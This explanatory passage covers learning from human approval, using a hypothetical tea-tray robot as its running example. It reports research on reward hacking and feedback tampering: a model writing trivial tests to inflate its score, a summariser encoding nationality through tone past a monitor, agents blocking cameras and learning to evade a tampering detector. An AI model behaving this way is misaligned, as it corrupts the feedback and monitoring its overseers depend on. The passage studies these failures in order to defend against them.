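| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
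| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of weights fits all four scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The tray robot's designer could fit weights for speed, noise and tidiness separately to the user's scores and the contractor's scores, then compare the two sets. Real scores vary from day to day, so each feature needs several clips. If the weights differ, the designer should follow the user's judgements, and the contractor can continue with instructions that explain the difference.

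Users can also disagree with their own earlier approvals. Someone may be pleased each time the robot brings biscuits but, after a month, wish it had stopped. Judging each action as it happens favours actions with immediate benefits, because the harm from a habit isn't visible in any single case.

The designer can ask the user about the same actions again a few weeks later and show how often the robot has taken them. Some answers will change for no particular reason, so the designer should also ask again about a second group of actions within a day. If 5% of approvals turn into rejections after a day and 20% after a few weeks, most of the later changes are probably regret or a real change of mind. The robot may have influenced a change of mind, so the later answer isn't necessarily better.

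### Re-judging 200 actions

An audit measures how often all these causes together produce a wrong approval. For the tray robot, it could run as follows:

1. Draw 200 judged actions at random, including both approved and rejected ones.
2. Give the user every camera view, the recorded state, the results of similar runs and as much time as they want.
3. Hide the approver's verdicts, so that they don't influence the user.
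4. Repeat about 40 of the actions later in the review, to see how often the user contradicts themselves.

Suppose the approver approved 160 of the 200 actions and the user rejects 24 of those. The false-approval rate, the share of approvals that the review overturns, is 24 ÷ 160 = 15%. The 95% interval is about 10% to 21%, so the audit rules out a rate of 3% but can't distinguish between 12% and 18%.

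The share of overturned approvals differs from the rate that Wen and colleagues report, which is the share of bad outputs that people approve. Suppose the user also agrees with 30 of the approver's 40 rejections. The sample then contains 24 + 30 = 54 bad actions, of which the approver approved 24, or 44%. An approver can therefore have a low share of overturned approvals and still miss nearly half of all bad actions, because most actions are good.

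To find the causes, the designer can return the 24 actions to the approver, mixed with others, and add one improvement at a time. The counts might come out like this:

| What the designer adds | Approvals that now become rejections |
|---|---|
| A rested approver, with the original information | 5 |
| The other camera views | 9 |
| The results of similar runs | 6 |
| The user's judgement in place of the approver's | 4 |

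In this case, another camera would prevent more mistakes than shorter sessions. The order affects the counts a little because some mistakes have two causes, but the largest count still shows where to start.

The review should also record how much harm each wrongly approved action could do. When Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from its coding agent, the grading used two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For the tray robot, a cup in the wrong place might score 0 for severity and a burn might score 10. The second scale helps reviewers distinguish the robot's mistakes from bad actions the user requested.

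An audit of this size can easily miss rare dangers. Even if none of the 160 approved actions could burn anyone, the true share of dangerous actions might still be as high as 3 ÷ 160, or about 1.9%. At that rate, 10,000 decisions could include nearly 190 dangerous actions.

### How training favours mistaken approvals

The audit describes the actions in the sample, but training changes which actions the robot takes. Most of the 24 mistakes may do little damage, because in the same state the approver gave a good action a higher score. Suppose only four of them, or 2% of the 200 actions, look better than every good alternative. If the robot chooses among 20 candidates at each decision, the chance that at least one of them is such an action is:

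1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

This assumes that overrated actions occur independently of one another. The trained robot takes an overrated action whenever one is available, because that action has the highest approval. About 66 of every 200 actions it chooses are therefore overrated, compared with about 4 in a random sample of 200 candidates.

This problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from, so its approver needs to be more reliable. With 100 candidates, at least one overrated action is available 87% of the time. With the tray robot's four moves, the figure is only 8% at each step, but a 30-step trip offers 120 moves in total, and the chance that at least one of them is overrated is 91%.

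Wen and colleagues found a comparable increase in a second experiment, which needed no programming. A language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each one. The researchers trained the model in two ways, and both made people approve more of its wrong answers:

| Source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
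|---|---|---|
| General comparisons of chatbot replies, made by the public | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Careful, unhurried judgements in the training data didn't prevent the problem.

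These were long arguments, which give a model far more opportunity to mislead people than a robot has in one step across a kitchen. An increase should still occur with robots, but it may not be the same size.

The designer should repeat the audit after each round of training, using actions that the robot has just chosen, and add a separate sample of the actions with the highest predicted approval. With about 160 approved actions in each audit, comparing two audits will usually detect a rise in the false-approval rate from 15% to 30%. Reliably detecting a rise from 15% to 25% takes about 250 approved actions in each.

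A quick look at a few runs can't replace testing because, as Wen and colleagues point out, designers are people too, and the same behaviour can mislead them. A detector that reads a model's internal activity was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

### What can stand as the true preference

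An audit compares the approvals with a separate verdict, which can also be wrong. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used the combined answers of three to five people who had no time limit, and for programming they used an average of 34 tests per problem. Both methods take too long for training but are practical for checking a sample.

A physical measurement is better still where one exists. The designer can weigh each cup before and after a trip, which shows how much tea the robot spilled even if no camera recorded it. But weighing the cups doesn't show whether the robot interrupted a conversation or whether the user minded.

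For matters of taste, the best available standard is usually the user's own verdict, given with full information and enough time. That verdict is least reliable where the user and the approver have the same blind spot. If neither knows that a cleaning product gives off harmful fumes, the user will confirm the approval and the audit will miss the mistake. The 15% is therefore the gap between a hurried judgement and a careful one. It does not include the further gap between the careful judgement and what is good for the user.

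The designer can measure part of that second gap by including actions whose results are already known from earlier runs, withholding those results, and checking how often the user judges the actions correctly. A specialist, such as a nurse if the user needs care, can help with important disagreements. If the user rejects an action at first but accepts it after hearing the reason for it, the designer should keep both verdicts and the reason, because the reason may reveal a feature that the state is missing.

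### Comparing whole rankings

So far the audit has compared single verdicts. A designer can also ask whether the learned reward function ranks runs in the same order as the user does, which is the kind of agreement that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes to score. A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

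Kendall's τ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the user and the reward function each rank ten clips, and the two rankings differ on five of the 45 pairs. Then τ = (40 − 5) ÷ 45 ≈ 0.78, which looks good.

But all five disagreements may involve the same clip. If the user ranks that clip sixth, the reward function ranks it first, and the other nine are in the same order in both rankings, exactly five pairs are reversed. A robot that maximises the reward will then repeat the user's sixth choice. If the reward function had instead swapped five separate pairs of neighbours, τ would be the same, but the robot would repeat the user's second choice.

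The programming experiment shows the same weakness with real people. The training reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63, so by this measure the reward was almost as good as a second human judge. Yet training on it led people to approve many more incorrect programs.

A myopic robot needs a narrower test. In each sampled state, the user scores every available action, and the designer subtracts the score of the robot's choice from the highest score. A difference of zero means the robot chose an action the user likes best. The average difference shows how far the robot's choices typically fall short of the highest score, and the states with the largest differences are the ones to show the approver next.

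## Keeping the robot from influencing the approvals it receives

An audit can find an approver's honest mistakes, but the scores may also be wrong because the robot has affected them. Feedback tampering is behaviour that changes the recorded feedback without improving what the feedback is meant to measure. The robot might disturb the equipment that stores the scores, or it might wear the approver down until they approve everything. The robot doesn't have to understand what it is doing, because training makes an action more likely whenever high scores happen to follow it.

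Suppose the tray robot can either serve tea, which has a true approval of 1, or disturb the equipment, which is useless and has a true approval of 0 but makes the next recorded score 5 points too high. In ordinary training on approval, the approver scores whichever action the robot has just taken, so the recorded score is 1 for serving tea and 0 + 5 = 5 for disturbing the equipment. The robot learns to disturb the equipment, even though the approver judged both actions correctly.

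### Judging one action while the robot takes another

Uesato and colleagues introduced decoupled approval, which separates the action the robot takes from the action the approver judges. In each state, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The robot carries out the first, and the approver scores the second, called the query action. The program learns only from that score.

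If both actions are equally likely, the four possible combinations are equally common and produce these recorded scores:

| The robot's action | Score when the query is serving | Score when the query is disturbing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 1 | 0 |
| Disturbing | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Serving is ahead by 1, which is the true difference. If the robot disturbed the equipment 90% of the time, the averages would be 5.5 and 4.5, and serving would still be ahead by 1.

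This works even if the approver doesn't notice the tampering. The robot also doesn't have to wait, as it would if the approver had to score each action before the robot took it.

Arbital's proposal contains an earlier form of the same idea. After the person scores a challenged action, the robot proposes a new action instead of carrying out the scored one. The scored action's effects therefore can't change its score, although its description could still mislead the person.

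### Why the disturbance cancels out

Write k for the query action and d for the recorded score. Uesato and colleagues update the policy after each score as follows:

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇π(s, k) ÷ π(s, k)

This is the COACH update with the query action in place of the action the robot took. The proof assumes that the disturbance adds the same amount c whatever the approver is judging:

d = δ(s, k) + c

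The amount c may depend on what the robot did, but not on k. To shorten the formulas, write g(k) for ∇π(s, k) ÷ π(s, k). The average update is then proportional to:

E[d × g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × g(k)] + E[c × g(k)]

Because the program draws the two actions independently, c and g(k) are independent, and the last term splits into a product:

E[c × g(k)] = E[c] × E[g(k)]

The second factor equals the sum of the changes in the action probabilities, Σ_k ∇π(s, k), which is zero, as in the derivation of COACH.

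The average update is therefore the same as it would be without the disturbance. In ordinary training, the robot's action and the judged action are the same, so c and g(k) are not independent and the term doesn't split into separate averages of c and g(k).

The cancellation holds only on average. With two equally likely actions and softmax probabilities, g(k) for the robot's preference for serving is +0.5 if the query is serving and −0.5 if it is disturbing. The four combinations in the table change that preference by 0.5, 0, 3 and −2.5 times the step size. Their average is 0.25, the same as with undisturbed scores, but one of the four updates is large and in the wrong direction. Big disturbances therefore make learning noisier. In ordinary training, the average would be −1, so the robot would gradually learn to tamper.

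Uesato and colleagues also built a version that predicts each action's score and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It queries some actions more often than others, so it has to update its predictions in smaller steps for the actions it queries often. Without this correction, the robot can still learn to tamper.

### Tampering in a simulated room

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode. The agent receives feedback through objects in the same world, and it can disturb those objects. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

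| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, with predicted scores | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, with predicted scores | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
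| Standard training on rewards the agent can't disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the feedback when it has nothing to gain from doing so, presumably by bumping into things. Agents trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients disturbed the feedback equally often.

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Training on approval, with γ = 0 because approval already covers later consequences, reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. These agents collected apples as intended and tampered only when they came across an opportunity on the way. Decoupling then removed their reason to tamper. It had little effect on the return, since the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 is smaller than the differences between repeated runs, which could be close to 1.

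Penalizing the agent for detected tampering did not work. The detector, a neural network, missed no tampering in a test on a standard agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to tamper without triggering it, and did so in 46% of episodes. A detector is more useful for deciding whether to release a finished robot, because the robot won't have practised evading it.

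In this experiment, a network trained on the true rewards gave the approvals, rather than a person. The results are averages over two random seeds. The approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. Training took about 100 million steps. At 5 seconds per judgement, a person would need about 139,000 hours to score one query per step, so a real robot would have to learn from an approval model for most of its training.

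### When decoupling isn't enough

The proof fails if an action raises only its own score. For example, the tray robot might cross the wet floor in a way that convinces the approver that crossing is safe. This raises the scores for crossing but not for the other routes.

Suppose the useless action adds 5 points only when the approver is judging that same action. If the robot takes it with probability p, its average recorded approval is 5 × p, while useful work still averages 1. At p = 50%, the useless action averages 2.5, which is higher than useful work. Below 20%, useful work has the higher average, and training makes the useless action even rarer. In ordinary training on approval, the useless action gets a 5 every time it is judged, however rare it is.

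Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee would still hold if such actions were rare enough at every step, but they have not proved it. If they are right, the robot's starting policy matters. A robot that begins by choosing at random among four moves takes the harmful one 25% of the time, which is already above the threshold in this example, whereas a robot that has first learned from human demonstrations may hardly ever take it.

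If an action replaces every score with the same number, no method can recover the approver's verdicts from the recorded scores.

Decoupling also makes the approver's job harder. They may see the robot go around through the hall but have to judge what would have happened if it had waited at the door. Imagined clips can help, but only over a few steps. Even when the queried action happens to be the one the robot took, the designer should not show the approver what the robot really did, because the effects of an action could then change its own score.

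Finally, a description alone can influence the approver. Arbital distinguishes influence that others can correct, such as a misleading explanation that another program rebuts, from influence that they can't, such as a threat. In an earlier version of the proposal, a slightly less intelligent program filtered everything before the person saw it. Arbital dropped this safeguard because the more intelligent programs might implicitly communicate with the filter itself, so its lower intelligence would guarantee little.

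### Tampering that takes several steps

A robot can also spend one step preparing to get higher scores later. Suppose the tray robot can serve tea twice and get a score of 1 each time. Alternatively, it can spend the first step interfering with the camera, for a score of 0, and then get a 6 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two plans are worth:

- serving twice: 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95
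- interfering first: 0 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.7

A robot that plans ahead interferes with the camera. A myopic robot considers only the approval for its first step, which is 1 for serving the tea and 0 for interfering with the camera, so it serves the tea.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The robot takes the action with the highest value of:

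r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the reward for the immediate result, and r_A is the approver's estimate of how much the action will help later. Their sum is an approval that accounts for all of the action's consequences, so the training is close to TAMER's. MONA adds the requirement that the approver predict these consequences without observing them.

The method is meant to prevent undesired strategies that need at least two steps to get a high return. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the training objective gives the robot a reason to influence the present state, reward and approval when it chooses an action, but not later ones. The robot can therefore still gain by misleading the approver about its current action. The method doesn't prevent a single harmful action that looks good to the approver, so each step should be small enough for the approver to judge accurately.

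### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each comparison, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Across ten random seeds, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

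The first result depends partly on which correct tests the scoring model rates higher. In an interview, Filan (2025) pointed out to David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, that trivial tests are also correct, so scoring correctness alone gives no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, and that the team had not tried scoring correctness alone. MONA needs an approver who rates the preparatory step at least slightly below an honest one, even without knowing what the step is for.

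In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. The model trained with MONA came close to 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded it by writing summaries with a more negative tone for one nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't.

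A monitoring model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none with either method. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such references, yet the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone alone. It seems to have avoided the subject even before training, so this experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused it to hide the information.

The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera and collect the reward twice. The agent did the task as intended when it had a planning horizon of one step and accurate approval, but it learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed this behavior.

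### Predicted results and observed results

The restriction on the approver was essential. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the predicted approval of each summary with the result when a separate, unchanging model made the decision. The summariser could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, but it learned to influence the other model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

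They describe six ways to arrive at an approval, here from the safest to the least safe:

| How the approver reaches a verdict | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if they finished the task themselves | Rejects good actions that they couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the robot continues | Rejects good actions whose point they can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | May learn that the score will be high, but not that the robot won't deserve it |
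| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The robot's action may steer them into completing a bad plan |
| Lets the robot finish in a simulator | Rewards most of the tricks that ordinary training would reward |
| Lets the robot finish in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.

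This conflicts with the remedy for an approver who misjudges consequences, which was to show them how similar trips had ended. Those records make the approval depend on observed results again. If the robot has learned to spill tea where no camera can see it, the records will make that route look better than it is, and the approver will favour it. The designer should therefore use measurements that the robot can't easily affect, such as the weight of the cups when a person collects them.

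### An approver who imagines the wrong future

An approver who judges actions by their predicted consequences can miss a harmful one, a weakness that Richard Ngo described in 2020 and Filan put to Lindner. Suppose a program writes the first paragraph of a book. The approver expects the finished book to sell well and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The program gets a high score for the first step of a harmful plan, even though its training is myopic.

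Lindner accepted that such a plan could be the best policy under MONA, but said training is unlikely to find it because the first steps of a harmful plan usually look odd and score lower than ordinary steps. Filan countered with the example of a program that makes slightly intoxicating chemicals. If the approver foresees that they will enjoy the next batch, they may approve each small step towards a stronger one. Lindner replied only that this seemed unlikely.

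The danger is greatest when the approver foresees an attractive result but not its cause. The tray robot's approver might correctly predict that a new route will lead to fewer recorded spills, without realising that the reason is a gap in camera coverage. An approver who doesn't foresee the lower count has no reason to favour the route, and one who knows about the gap will reject it. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is rare, though he agreed that prediction markets could produce it. The experiments don't show how often it occurs with human approvers.

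### The cost in performance

A robot trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the approver can't see why its steps are good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during a match in 2016 and later proved brilliant. Filan thinks the example overstates this limitation, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. That would quantify the loss in performance, which the three test settings can't do because ordinary training exploited faulty rewards in all of them.

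In theory, MONA can do better than imitation, which at best repeats what the expert would have done. If r_A equals the return an expert would expect to get after the action, the trained robot does at least as well as the expert in every state, because it takes the next step that the expert estimates to be best.

The designer can trade safety for performance by lengthening the horizon. In the grid, longer horizons generally helped the agent complete the task but also led to more tampering. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. A designer seldom knows how many steps the shortest harmful plan needs, so they have to set the horizon cautiously. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

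Their grid experiments used approval computed from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used learned approval instead. One classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to tampering, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

| Training in the grid | Tampering | Intended behaviour |
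|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they don't independently confirm the original result. The third comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. A designer who sees no tampering in a short trial should therefore keep training the robot until it does its task reliably, then measure how often it tampers.
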